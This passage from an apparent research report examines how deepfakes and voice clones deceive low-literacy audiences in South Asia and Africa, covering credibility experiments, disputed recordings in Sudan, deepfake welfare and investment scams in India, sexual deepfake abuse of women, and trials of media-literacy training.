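Only three participants (1.7%) had stopped at primary school, so the 33% figure comes almost entirely from people who could read the story themselves. A text can affect people who cannot read only after someone reads it aloud to them, and they then hear it in a voice they know.

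The main experiment on deepfakes themselves comes from the United States. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with technology companies and a professional actor to make deepfakes of politicians, and found them about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. This seems to contradict the Indian result, where video had a 25-point lead over text.

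The results may differ because of what the videos showed. Deepfakes of politicians mostly show somebody talking, and a written quotation conveys nearly as much. A video of plastic going into a machine and rice coming out is much stronger evidence than a written description of it. If this explanation is right, the American result is a poor guide to current generators, which can invent whole scenes as well as mouth movements. The two groups of participants also differed in country, schooling and experience of online video, any of which could explain the gap.

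Believing that a video is genuine is also different from being persuaded by it. Researchers at MIT tested the two separately with political messages, and *Video May Be More Believable Than Text But Not Necessarily More Persuasive* (Hendrix, 2021) reports that video's advantage over text was mainly in seeming real. That is reassuring for campaign advertisements, which aim to change votes, but a kidnapping clip does most of its damage once parents believe that the event happened.

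Trust in fake video may be falling. The International Panel on the Information Environment pooled 60 results from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), the more recent studies found AI-written text more credible than earlier studies did, and visual fakes, including deepfakes, less credible. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* concludes from this that policymakers worry too much about deepfakes and too little about text.

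That advice suits people who read their news, but people who get it by voice note will encounter AI-written text only when it is read aloud, which a sender can now have software do in seconds. Audio may be especially effective in South Asia. Work published by Harvard's Shorenstein Center found that voice messages corrected false claims better than text or video in India and Pakistan, though the researchers did not know whether this would hold elsewhere.

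### The comparison that would isolate AI's effect

To find out whether AI makes people easier to fool, researchers would need to present the same false claim as a synthetic video, a cheapfake and text, and randomly assign people with different levels of literacy to see one version. An interviewer would read the text aloud to anyone who needed it. Each version would also need a true counterpart, to distinguish people who can spot false claims from people who doubt everything.

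Suppose the shares who believed the false claim came out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Text | Cheapfake | Synthetic video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who read easily | 30% | 45% | 46% |
| People who read little | 40% | 55% | 65% |

In this example, changing from text to a cheapfake raises susceptibility by 15 points in both rows, which is the effect of video. Changing from a cheapfake to a synthetic video adds 1 point for people who read easily and 10 points for people who read little, which is the effect of AI. An experiment on university students would not have detected the larger AI effect in the second group.

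Detecting the 10-point effect reliably would take about 370 people per version, and showing that it differs between literacy groups would take more than 900 per version in each group. Sundar and colleagues had 60 per format. Larger samples are feasible in the region, since Ali, Qazi and Raza planned to enrol 2,800 people in Lahore for a trial of training (*Countering Deepfake Misinformation Among Low Digital Literacy Populations*, 2023). The closest existing studies each cover one part of the design.

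| Study | What people judged | Who took part | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar and colleagues | The same false stories as video, audio and text | 180 Indians, nearly all with secondary schooling or more | AI-made versions and true stories |
| Barari and colleagues | Political misinformation as deepfake, audio and text | Americans | People who read little |
| LUMS | True and false news, all in cloned voices | People in Pakistan with low digital literacy | Versions made without AI |
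| Shahid and colleagues | Three deepfakes and one real clip, with different content | 36 Indians, most of them educated | Random assignment and a measure of belief in a claim |

The Delhi health trial did show synthetic video to women who read little, but not to deceive them.

Because this experiment keeps the claim fixed, even a perfect version would not show how AI widens the range of lies that can be told with video. A forger without AI has to find footage that roughly fits the lie, and for many lies there is none. No old clip exists of a particular village's headman warning that kidnappers are on the road to that village, but somebody could make one with AI. For claims like this, which a rumour-monger could previously only write or say, the relevant gap in the table would be between text and synthetic video, 16 points for the first group and 25 for the second. A second experiment could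 test this by letting people with and without AI tools make the most convincing version of a lie they can.

### Disbelieving what is true

People can also mistake real clips for fakes, as nearly a quarter of the Indian participants did with the Khan clip. The interviewers had warned them that some of the clips were fake, so the figure probably exaggerates how suspicious they would be of a film star's video in everyday life.

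Müller and Choong found the clearest sign that this error is growing when they repeated a game that Müller and others had run in 2021 with 472 people.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips correctly called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips correctly called real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Real clips wrongly called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% |

They conclude that listeners are no worse at hearing the faults in synthetic speech but have come to distrust real speech. The first claim is doubtful, because greater suspicion alone should have raised the share of fakes they caught. By the usual model for such tests, listeners with the skill of 2021 and the suspicion of 2026 would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but the 2026 listeners caught 71%. The gap between the share of fakes and the share of real clips that listeners called fake shrank from 45.6 to 35.3 percentage points. Listeners became more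 suspicious and also worse at telling fakes from real speech, most likely because the fakes had improved.

Differences in the clips may explain some of the change. Several of the real recordings in 2026 came from collections that did not exist in 2021, and they may have been harder to recognise as genuine. The game also showed the most deceptive fakes more often, and half of its clips were fake, so players had reason to be suspicious.

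Suppose 10 of every 1,000 everyday voice notes are fake. A listener who judged them as people did in the 2026 game would reject about 7 of the fakes and about 355 of the real ones. Hardly anyone judges a relative's voice note that way, but a campaign that taught people to do so would do far more harm than good, at least while fakes are rare.

Listeners may also be more suspicious of some recordings than others. Müller and Choong cite research in which preconceptions about accents and background noise misled listeners. City listeners could therefore dismiss a real recording of a flood or a beating made by a villager with a regional accent and a cheap phone. All the clips in the game were in English, so applying the finding here is a guess.

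People also doubt what they would prefer to be false. In a second task, Barari and colleagues' American participants often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. According to PoliSciData's summary, party loyalty strongly affected how well people judged real videos but not deepfakes. Now that AI has made video easier to forge, loyal supporters have a new excuse to dismiss real footage.

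Seeing one deepfake can reduce trust in other news about the same person. *Adjusting news accuracy perceptions after deepfakes exposure* (Ahmed, Wang and Bee, 2023) reports a survey experiment on this in India. Participants rated the accuracy of news about a person and then watched either a malicious deepfake of that person or an informational video featuring them. Those who saw the deepfake lowered their ratings of the earlier news more. People who did better on a test of cognitive ability were no less affected.

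The deepfake may have had this effect because it made viewers distrust media about the person, or because it worked as an ordinary smear, which lowered their opinion of the person and made good news about them seem less likely. A third group who watched a damaging cheapfake would have separated these explanations, and without that group the experiment does not show that AI was responsible. The experiment also tested only news about the person in the deepfake, so it is not evidence that viewers lost trust in news generally. Which explanation is right hardly matters to the victim, because either way a false video made people doubt reports they had been inclined to accept.

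Telling people about AI can have a similar effect, even without showing them a deepfake. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed participants short videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create political disinformation or art. Afterwards, participants were more likely to call online news false but no better at telling true news from false. *The Intersection of Deepfake Technology, Post-Truth Media, and Credibility Judgments* (Iqbal and Abbasi, 2026) found that Pakistani university students' awareness of deepfakes did not by itself predict how they judged credibility, but general media literacy was associated with better evaluation. People who read little differ from both groups and may start out more trusting, since many of the newer users in the Indian interviews believed almost everything they saw online.

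### Recordings from Sudan's war

When people learn that recordings can be faked, a person caught on tape can say that the recording is fake. The benefit of doing so is called the liar's dividend. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, compared how people on X, formerly Twitter, responded to a fake that they could have believed and to a genuine recording that somebody called fake. Both examples are from Sudan, where the army and a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. Mohamed classified the most-liked comments to make the comparison.

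In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted what he presented as a recording of Sudan's army commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, ordering attacks on civilians. The fact-checkers Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol posted that opponents had used AI to make a leaked recording of him and others discussing the 2018 revolution and leading politicians. Investigators found that the recording was authentic.

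| | Gould's post of the fake al-Burhan recording | Ardol's post calling a real recording fake |
|---|---|---|
| Comments classified | 106 | 105 |
| Distrusted the post | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Trusted the post | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Commonest reason for distrust | Distrust of the source | AI could not have made the recording |

Commenters seemed to judge both cases correctly, but few rejected the al-Burhan recording because it sounded artificial. Of the reasons Mohamed identified, 10% concerned AI. Another 37% concerned Gould himself, whom commenters accused of bias or of serving the army's enemies. Facts made up 19%, such as his mistaken description of al-Burhan as head of the Muslim Brotherhood, and 15% expressed support for the army.

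A further 16% came from people who objected to Gould's account of the recording but not to the recording itself. Some argued that the buildings al-Burhan mentioned were near military sites and that the army was right to use them. Mohamed counts these people as distrustful because the classification covers the whole post. The percentages imply about 24 such people. Together with the 10 or so who trusted the post, up to a third of the commenters may have accepted a fake recording as real. The 82.1% therefore measures how many people rejected Gould's message, and a smaller share rejected the audio.

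Ardol's attempt at a liar's dividend failed almost completely, since only two of the 105 comments accepted it. His reputation counted against him, and one commenter told him he was not important enough for anyone to fake. About half of those who disbelieved him gave the technical reason that AI could not have produced the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. That was good reasoning in 2023, but it weakens as generators improve, and listeners may not be able to rely on it when the next politician tries the same excuse.

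These comments came from X users who follow politics closely and are willing to argue in writing, so the sample excludes people who cannot write. Mohamed looked at the most-liked comments, and notes that X's algorithm may show posts mainly to people who already hold certain views. In Sudan, a good deal of the disinformation spreads through WhatsApp groups, and a private group may have no critic of the sender to point out an error.

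Disbelief spread much further in another Sudanese case. Early in the war, the army's supporters claimed that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo (known as Hemedti), the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, was dead. They dismissed every new video of him as AI, a double or even a robot. Deepfake detection tools found no evidence that the footage was AI-made. In a Beam Reports survey that Mohamed cites, 378 people had seen a video of Hemedti after the rumour began. Of these, 52.6% believed it was real, and the rest either distrusted it or were unsure. A third of the wider sample of 557 said the news of his death had made them happy, which helps explain why they might hold on to the rumour.

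Some of that doubt was reasonable, because fake recordings of Hemedti existed. In March 2024 somebody made one in which he appeared to plot with civilian politicians before the war. Mohamed describes it as one of several that members of the public created as satire or as a warning about AI. People had identified it as AI-generated, but others later shared it as authentic, and national television broadcast it. Viewers who relied on television heard it without the explanation that had come with it.

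## Fraud and sexual-image abuse

Forwarding caps do little against fraud and blackmail, because a single message can hurt someone, whereas a rumour does most of its damage after many people have heard it. In the earlier branching example, a message that only one reader in 2,000 acted on would die out at once. But a fraudster who pays to show an advertisement to 100,000 people and takes Rs 400 (about $4.50) from one in 2,000 of them collects Rs 20,000 without anyone forwarding it.

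Most of the evidence in this section concerns synthetic media directly. But it comes from police warnings, journalists' interviews and workshops, so it describes individual cases and seldom shows how common they are.

### Free motorcycles from the prime minister

On 19 October 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), a home ministry agency, warned about Facebook and Instagram advertisements for nonexistent welfare schemes. Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026) reports that the advertisements used deepfakes of Narendra Modi, finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman and state chief ministers to promise financial help. Victims lost money through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between Indian bank accounts in seconds.

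Some of the fraudsters phoned their targets from Pakistani numbers, according to Hindustan Times' *I4C flags fake govt scheme ads on Meta, calls from Pakistan numbers* (2026). The +92 prefix helps only people who know that Indian numbers start with +91, and it does not prove that the caller is in Pakistan. Rajasthan's police also warned about UPI collect requests, in which the fraudster asks for a payment and the victim approves it with a PIN, according to the Hindi newspaper Pratahkal (2026). Someone who reads little could easily mistake the request for a notice that money is arriving.

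*Modi Cheapfakes, Election Freebies* (Bhardwaj, 2025) gives the best account of what happens after someone responds to such an advertisement. Around the 2025 Bihar election, scammers laid a clone of Modi's voice over real footage of his speeches, so that he seemed to announce free phones, laptops and motorcycles. Bhardwaj calls the clips cheapfakes because the editing was crude, but the cloned voice makes them deepfakes. The clips led viewers to web pages that collected names, phone numbers and details of Aadhaar, India's national identity number.

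Bhardwaj interviewed labourers who had left their names and numbers under the clips. A caller asked Akul Sharma, a construction worker in Delhi, for Rs 30,000 to cover delivery and paperwork. Sharma refused because Modi had said the motorcycle was free. Ramesh Mandawat, a factory worker in Rajasthan, heard that his motorcycle would arrive three or four days after he paid a fee of Rs 500 or Rs 1,000. He offered to pay after it arrived. Mangesh, a construction labourer in Pune, sent Rs 400 and a photograph of his Aadhaar card. He stopped when a second caller asked for another Rs 2,000.

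All three men believed the deepfake video until Bhardwaj told them it was a scam. Two still kept their money because they would not pay for something free or pay before delivery. This ordinary caution about payments requires no reading, and it works just as well when voice clones improve. But three interviews are too few to show how common it is, and the men probably read better than the cleaner in Delhi, since they had typed public comments.

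Fraudsters can run the same scheme without AI. In November 2026 police in Ahmedabad warned of a written message offering Rs 8,000 from Modi for Diwali (Prokerala's *Gujarat* (2026)). It led to a website that told people to share the offer with five WhatsApp groups or 20 friends, then gave them a code to enter in their WhatsApp settings. Entering the code gave the fraudsters control of the account. A deepfake of Modi speaking can reach people who could not read that message, but nobody has tested whether it also deceives a larger share of people who can.

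### Investors, employees and relatives

Other deepfake frauds target people with savings. Rajasthan's police described one version in June 2026, in which a deepfake of a well-known investor draws people into a WhatsApp or Telegram group full of invented success stories. The group sends them to a trading app that shows growing profits but blocks withdrawals and demands more fees (*AI Deepfakes & Fake Investment Apps* (2026)). In one deepfake of Sitharaman, the finance minister appeared to promise Rs 1 million a month for an investment of Rs 22,000, according to the news site Storyboard18.

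Sri Lankan fraudsters have used deepfakes of the president and the central bank governor in the same way. *Deepfakes in the Global South* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2026) mentions both cases and draws on workshops with 49 journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers, activists and others in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. One Indian participant described a patient who stopped taking prescribed medicine after a deepfake of a medical professional recommended an unproven treatment.

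India's securities regulator has warned of a "Boss Scam", in which fraudsters impersonate chief executives to make company finance teams transfer money (Nanjappa, 2026, *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur*).

Fraud using a relative's cloned voice could be the most dangerous kind for people who read little, since they depend on voices to know who is calling. In the South African opinion article *AI voice cloning threatens trust as elections approach*, Mvelase (2026) argues that a familiar voice no longer guarantees identity and that fraudsters use urgency and fear to make people act before they check. The cases above involve public figures and company bosses, and it would be hard to establish how often fraudsters clone relatives' voices. A mother who hears her son crying on a bad line cannot say afterwards whether she heard a clone, an actor or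 a stranger she mistook for him in her panic. Few people record their calls, so the police usually cannot tell either. Hanging up and ringing the son's usual number helps protect her in all three cases.

I4C warned in June 2026 of another scam, in which fraudsters may record someone's face during a bogus job interview or other video call, and then use AI to pass a bank's face check as that person (Prokerala's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026)). Practice at spotting deepfakes would not help the victim, because the fraudsters show the fake only to the bank's system.

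### What the loss figures cover

Indians reported losing Rs 75 billion to cyber fraud in 2023 and Rs 228 billion (roughly $2.7 billion) in 2024, according to The Week's *Citizens lost over Rs 22 845 crore to cyber criminals in 2024* (2025). For 2025, Free Press Journal's *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* gives Rs 225 billion and the news agency IANS gives Rs 198 billion. The rupee amounts below for each type of fraud are calculated from IANS's percentages.

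| Type of fraud, India, 2025 | Share of losses | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Investment schemes | 77% | Rs 153 billion |
| "Digital arrest" | 8% | Rs 16 billion |
| Credit cards | 7% | Rs 14 billion |
| Sextortion | 4% | Rs 8 billion |
| E-commerce | 3% | Rs 6 billion |
| Apps and malware | 1% | Rs 2 billion |

In a digital arrest, callers posing as police or court officials tell victims they are under arrest and must pay. Synthetic media could play a part in most of these types, but no official category covers it separately. The national reporting portal sorts complaints only into crimes against women and children, financial fraud, and everything else (IndiaSpend's *#DataViz*). The police categories for 2024 listed in The Pioneer's *Telangana ranked first in cyber fraud* include online banking, cards and cash machines, but not AI. Nobody can therefore calculate AI's share of the losses from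 these records.

Losses tripled in 2024 and then stayed level or fell in 2025, while the number of AI items that BOOM debunked doubled. This is weak evidence against AI being the main cause of the losses, since they would probably have kept rising if it were. But banks were also getting better at blocking suspicious payments, which could have hidden an increase.

The records also contain little information about who the victims are. In December 2025 the government told parliament that it had no separate figures by age, according to Outlook Money, and literacy is harder to record than age. Losses in 2025 averaged roughly Rs 90,000 per complaint, which suggests that most of the money came from people with savings. Oneindia's *MHA Warns Against Fake Investment Ads and Deepfake Scams Flooding Social Media* describes victims including a 57-year-old Bengaluru woman who lost Rs 37.5 million and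 a 25-year-old who lost Rs 1.26 million after seeing an advertisement with a real broker's logo.

UPI fraud involves smaller sums. Government figures given to the Parliament of India show 1.34 million incidents in the financial year 2023–24, worth Rs 10.9 billion, or about Rs 8,100 each. Mangesh's Rs 400 is far below that average, and a labourer has little reason to spend a morning reporting it. Poor people probably make up a much larger share of the victims than of the money lost. Still, the interviews with labourers are better evidence than any official figure that working-class Indians respond to these advertisements.

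These totals all come from India and are a poor guide to losses in Pakistan, Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, where banking habits and payment systems differ. The method should still work wherever people can send money by phone in seconds, as Kenyans do with the mobile-money service M-Pesa.

### Getting money back and taking advertisements down

Indian victims can call a national helpline, 1930, or report online, and I4C's system then tries to block the money before fraudsters withdraw it. The system had saved Rs 112 billion by the end of June 2026, Free Press Journal reports. The total at the end of 2025 seems to have been Rs 82 billion, about 15% of the Rs 530 billion Indians reported losing over six years.

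The home ministry noted in Oneindia's report that fraudsters move the money through several accounts, which makes it hard to recover. Victims therefore need to realise quickly that they have been defrauded, but the welfare scam delays this. Had Mandawat paid, he would have waited three or four days for a motorcycle, with no reason to call anyone.

A safeguard that requires nothing from the victim may suit new users better. Indian banks share a registry of suspect accounts, and by early 2026 they had used it to decline payments worth Rs 95 billion, according to News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026). That is slightly more than the Rs 86 billion saved through complaints by then, although some of the declined payments may have been legitimate.

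Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Bhardwaj that it was using facial recognition to find advertisements that misuse famous faces. As evidence of progress, it said user reports of such scams had fallen by 22% worldwide, relative to all advertisements shown, in the first half of 2025. But users can only report scams they recognise, and Sharma, Mandawat and Mangesh did not recognise theirs. If deepfakes became more convincing, reports could fall while the number of victims rose. Bhardwaj also cites Reuters' finding that Meta internally estimated its platforms showed 15 billion scam advertisements a day. Meta called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive".

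The advertisements have continued despite public fact-checks. In July 2025 the government's Press Information Bureau exposed investment deepfakes of Modi and the former central bank governor Shaktikanta Das (OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Falsely Show Indian Leaders Endorsing Fraudulent Investment Schemes* (2025)). It debunked videos of Sitharaman that August and another on 31 July 2026, according to Organiser's *Fact Check* (2026). Less than three months later, I4C warned about welfare advertisements that used her face.

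The fact-checks may have saved some readers from losing money, though nobody has measured what would have happened without them. But a fraudster can replace a debunked video with a new one, and a viewer can pay within minutes of seeing it. A correction published the next day can still reach most of a rumour's eventual audience, but it comes too late for anyone who has already sent a fraudster an instant payment.

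### Why a suspected fake can still harm a woman

With AI, a man can turn an ordinary picture of a woman's face into a sexual image and blackmail her with it. Previously he needed a real sexual image or some skill in editing photographs. Participants in a workshop run by Gamage and colleagues in Bangladesh said that synthetic pornography and manipulated intimate images were routinely used against women journalists, activists and students, sometimes for extortion. Lawyers and activists at the workshop had clients who had suffered severe anxiety, withdrawn from social life and, in extreme cases, thought of suicide.

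The women depicted knew the images were false, so their distress is clear evidence that the harm does not depend only on deceiving people.

Part of the harm is humiliation, which a viewer's doubts do not undo. Another part comes from what people expect others to think. A young woman's brother may be certain that a video of her is fake but still expect some neighbours to believe it and others to gossip as if they did. If every family in the street reasons this way, they may all treat her as disgraced although hardly anyone believes the video. No experiment here has tested this, but it would explain why a crude deepfake can be enough to cause harm.

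A threat to share a sexual image can work before anyone else has seen it. The blackmailer only needs the woman to fear what her father or husband would do. Fact-checkers have nothing to check at this stage because the image has not been published.

People who target women in public life with deepfakes often aim to drive them out. In Pakistan in 2024, a sexually explicit deepfake of Azma Bukhari, the information minister of Punjab province, circulated widely (Mazhar, in *When Reality is Manufactured*). A second deepfake, which showed her insulting political opponents, appeared within weeks. Yasal Munim of Media Matters for Democracy, a Pakistani organisation, told Mazhar that such attacks are meant to deter women from politics altogether. Sri Lankan participants in the workshops also said that synthetic content about female candidates had a silencing effect. There is less evidence from Africa,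 but women candidates in Uganda's 2026 election also faced deepfakes.

### Reporting the abuse

Indian authorities received more than 950,000 complaints of cybercrime against women and children in five years, about 520 a day. The Hindu nationalist magazine Organiser reported the figure from data given to parliament in *Over 9.5 lakh cyber crimes against women and children in five years* (2026). It does not show how many complaints involved AI or sexual images. India Development Review explains that police records also omit some cybercrimes because, under the principal offence rule, police count a crime with several parts only under the most serious one. Cyberstalking that ends in murder is therefore recorded only as murder. The Rs 8 billion recorded for sextortion covers only money, so it would leave out a woman who gave in to a different demand.

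Many women never file a complaint. When a woman uses her husband's phone, he may see the threat first. If she keeps the image as evidence, it stays on a phone that the family shares, and if she deletes it, she has less to show the police. If the police call back, her husband may answer. Her family may also take the phone away, which gives her a reason to stay silent even if she expects them to believe her. These obstacles follow from how people share phones, but none of the studies here asked women in that position whether they had reported abuse. Gamage and colleagues note that their participants, who were mostly professionals, do not represent rural or low-literacy people, and the clients those participants described had at least reached a lawyer or an activist.

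Finding a lawyer was often not enough. A lawyer in Bangladesh had taken on several clients with evidence of deepfake abuse but found no law that covered it. Some women also have reason to fear the police. The Bangladeshi authorities used the Digital Security Act of 2018, then the country's main law on online offences, against journalists and activists, who are frequent targets of sexual deepfakes. The Pakistani journalist Asad Ali Toor told Mazhar that Pakistan had used its cybercrime law to suppress independent reporting.

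Platforms were no easier to reach. The same Bangladeshi lawyer had no contact at any platform who would accept a takedown complaint. In India, a fact-checker who sent forensic evidence about synthetic election content got automated rejections for insufficient evidence. At the workshop, a Sri Lankan technologist showed manipulated political content in Sinhala that had stayed online for weeks despite several reports, while similar English content had disappeared within hours. The last two examples were political, and platforms may act faster on nudity, which their software can recognise in any language. India has also tightened its rules on removing deepfakes since the workshops.

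A powerful victim can expect more attention. Bukhari complained promptly to Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency, which later arrested several people for spreading a different deepfake, of the province's chief minister. An ordinary woman has no press office, and publicity could make things worse for her, because everyone who reads a fact-check of a sexual deepfake learns that the video exists. Soch Fact Check debunked the second Bukhari video quickly, but the video had already reached millions of people.

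The facts probably still matter to the people closest to her. In the vigilantism experiment, corrections reduced support for the mob even among prejudiced listeners. Those rumours concerned religion, and evidence may do less to reduce sexual shame. But if the blackmailer's power depends on the reaction of the woman's father or husband, a private explanation from someone her relative trusts, before the image arrives, could weaken the threat more than a public correction afterwards. Advocates and lawyers could offer that service, and a woman who cannot read could request it by phone if she has one she can safely use.

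## Teaching people to recognise false messages

Training can reach people before they see a false message, unlike a fact-check. In Bihar, a four-month course made teenagers clearly better at telling true claims from false ones, and most of the gain remained four months later. Shorter lessons in South Asia and Africa have mostly produced small gains or none.

Almost all of these trials used ordinary misinformation. The published tests of lessons about synthetic media involved groups such as American adults and university students, so it is unknown whether those lessons would help people with low literacy.

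### Lessons of a few minutes

In 2017 Facebook put tips for spotting false news at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries, and a year later WhatsApp printed a version of them in Indian and Pakistani newspapers. A 2020 study by Andrew Guess and colleagues, summarised by Ali and Qazi, tested such tips in India. Highly educated Indians who read the tips online became better at judging news, a gain that Amar and colleagues put at 0.11 standard deviations, but the benefit faded. Villagers who barely knew social media heard the tips from an interviewer and did not improve.

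The villagers had different schooling and internet experience from the online group, and they heard the tips instead of reading them, so the comparison can't show why they learned nothing. One possible reason is that tips are of little use to someone who has never thought to doubt what a phone shows them. Badrinathan (2020), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, quotes Geeta, a woman in the Bihar town of Arrah who had recently bought a smartphone, as saying "I feel like God is directly communicating with me" when it lit up with news from a distant city.

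Ali and Qazi tried two ways of teaching people in Lahore to recognise false messages. They divided participants by neighbourhood into three groups of 250, so that people would not pass the lesson on to neighbours in another group. One group received no lesson. Another watched a three-minute video in Urdu, which advised viewers to look for a missing or unknown source, altered pictures or careless language, and wording meant to provoke strong emotions. The last group watched the same video and then received personal feedback from an interviewer, who went through three false stories the participant had judged earlier, said whether each answer had been right, and pointed out the feature that showed the story was false.

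The video alone had no detectable effect. With feedback, people became 0.14 standard deviations better at recognising false stories, and they more often gave a feature of the story, such as its source, as the reason for their answer. The gain came mainly from men and from people who already had better digital skills. Women who received feedback became more likely to call both false and true stories fake, and did not get better at telling them apart.

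Fifteen months later the researchers phoned participants and asked about COVID-19 rumours. By then nearly everyone judged the rumours well, with or without a lesson. The trained participants did better only on items they had not come across before, by 0.09 SD. This is modest evidence that a few minutes of personal attention can have a lasting effect.

Gottlieb, Adida and Moussa (2022) got similar results in Côte d'Ivoire with a four-minute video of a French journalist presenting tips. Amar and colleagues cite gains of 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations. The journalist presumably spoke French, which Ivorians with little schooling are less likely to understand, so the gains may not extend to them.

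Lessons can also be sent as chat messages, at almost no cost. *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2024) tested many short messages over Facebook Messenger with 7,498 Kenyans and 7,794 Nigerians. Among the messages that addressed the user's habits, Facebook's tips and a prompt to think about accuracy did best in the first round. In a final test, the accuracy prompt slightly reduced people's stated willingness to share false posts about COVID-19. The participants were Facebook users taking part in a written chat, so the result is weak evidence about people who cannot read. A spoken version would be easy to send as a voice note.

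### Inoculation by game and video

Inoculation, also called prebunking, exposes people to a small dose of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. In the online game Bad News, players try to build a following by spreading misinformation. They learn to impersonate others, provoke outrage and invent conspiracy theories.

In an Indian study of 1,002 people, participants judged headlines better after playing the game than before. But the headlines before and after were different, and everyone saw the two sets in the same order, so the second set may simply have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indians and swapped the order for about half of them. Overall, the players were no better at telling true headlines from false ones after the game. These participants spoke fluent English and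 more than half had a postgraduate education, so low literacy does not explain the failure. A trial of this size could have missed a very small gain, but it should have detected one as large as the earlier study reported.

In *Gamified Inoculation Against Misinformation in India* (2023), Harjani, Basol and colleagues tested a game based on the same idea. Amar and colleagues list the game among the lessons that failed when researchers adapted them for offline use.

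*Countering Misinformation in India through Prebunking*, the largest Indian test, used five comic live-action videos starring a well-known influencer. Each video was about one trick, such as taking a picture out of context or blaming a minority. The test included two field studies, with 4,272 and 1,676 people, and a YouTube study with 129,710. Viewers became better at recognising some of the tricks in some of the studies, but not consistently.

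In follow-up discussions, the researchers found that most viewers thought the videos were entertaining and useful, and that participants were not used to rating a series of social media posts, which was how the trials measured learning. An unfamiliar test could hide real learning, especially among people with little schooling, but enjoying a video isn't evidence of learning from it.

### An hour at home in Gaya

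Badrinathan tested a longer lesson in the city of Gaya, in Bihar, during India's 2019 general election. Interviewers visited 1,224 people at home for 45 to 60 minutes, which included a questionnaire, so the lesson itself took less than the hour usually reported. Participants had to have their own phone with WhatsApp and six months of working internet, so the trial tested established users rather than newcomers. Only one household in five had somebody who qualified.

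The interviewer demonstrated Google's reverse image search, which finds where a picture has appeared before, and the website of the fact-checkers Alt News. The interviewer then explained why four recent political stories were false and left a flyer with six tips. The four stories favoured the BJP for a third of the participants and hurt it for another third. The remaining third heard a talk about plastic pollution instead.

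About two weeks later, interviewers returned with 14 stories, 12 of them false. People who had received the lesson were no better on average at picking out the false ones.

This result is weaker evidence against training than it seems. Participants already classified an average of 9.91 of the 12 false stories correctly, and fewer than a tenth believed half of those stories, so they had little room to improve. The trial was also fairly small. By a standard calculation, comparing 816 trained people with 408 others would miss a true gain of 0.14 SD, the size Ali and Qazi found, about one time in three.

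The average also hides the fact that the lesson made BJP supporters less likely to recognise false stories that favoured their party, while other participants improved. Badrinathan assigned people to lessons separately within each political camp, which makes the comparison fair. She attributes the backfire to motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to keep a belief they like. The timing may also have mattered, because the visits took place during an election campaign, when someone debunking political stories can easily look like an opponent. Corrections did work on prejudiced listeners in the later mob-violence experiment, so resistance seems to depend on the subject and the setting.

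### Four months of classes in Bihar

Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues designed a much longer course for teenagers, working with DataLEADS, a media literacy organisation in Delhi, and Jeevika, a Bihar state government agency. The classes took place after school in 100 community libraries between November 2023 and March 2024. The researchers offered each pupil four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between and a summary sheet to take home.

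The first session explained what misinformation is and the harm it can do, using local examples such as doctored images from WhatsApp groups. The second covered bias, including people's tendency to accept claims that confirm their views. In the third, pupils learned to judge a source, search for the origin of a picture and look for the "Forwarded many times" label. The last session covered vaccines and how to disagree with relatives. One pupil played a parent who repeats a false claim at dinner, and another had to respond politely, which is difficult in families that expect children to defer to adults.

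The teachers taught pupils to notice emotional language, not to trust a claim just because it came from someone of their own community, and to ask who would know. For a health claim, that might be the village's government health worker. The teachers did not recommend particular newspapers or channels.

The researchers enrolled 13,592 pupils in 583 villages and randomly assigned about half of the villages to the course. Pupils in the other villages had four sessions of conversational English. Families had signed up for a free government certificate course before the assignment, and pupils learned their subject only at the first class. This is a better comparison than no lesson, because both groups gave up the same afternoons and worked towards the same sort of certificate. Pupils attended about three of the four sessions on average.

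In the weeks after the course, interviewers reached 12,008 of the households and asked the pupils to rate four true and four false health claims. The trained pupils were better at telling true claims from false ones than the pupils who were taught English instead, by 0.32 SD. This average includes pupils who were assigned to the course but missed classes, so it understates the effect on those who attended. Six of the eight claims had not come up in class, and the result held when the other two were excluded. Belief that cow urine cures COVID-19 fell most, by 0.44 SD, and belief that mobile phone towers cause cancer fell least, by 0.18 SD.

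Pupils also became more discerning about what they would share and which sources they trusted (0.21 SD each). They said they would rely less on traditional healers and home remedies for serious illness. However, they were no better than pupils in the English classes at answering questions about the biases they had studied, so they seem to have learned to apply the lessons without remembering the theory.

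Four months after the course, the researchers phoned a random subsample of 2,059 pupils and found that the gain on health claims was still 0.26 standard deviations. Reviews of similar school lessons on health claims have generally found short-term benefits, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association.

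The interviewers also asked about political stories that had gone viral during the 2024 election. The course had avoided politics because of the partnership with the government, but trained pupils were 0.31 standard deviations better at telling true political stories from false ones. This result is the strongest sign that they had learned a general skill, since no teacher could have given them the answers.

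#### Did they learn a skill or only suspicion?

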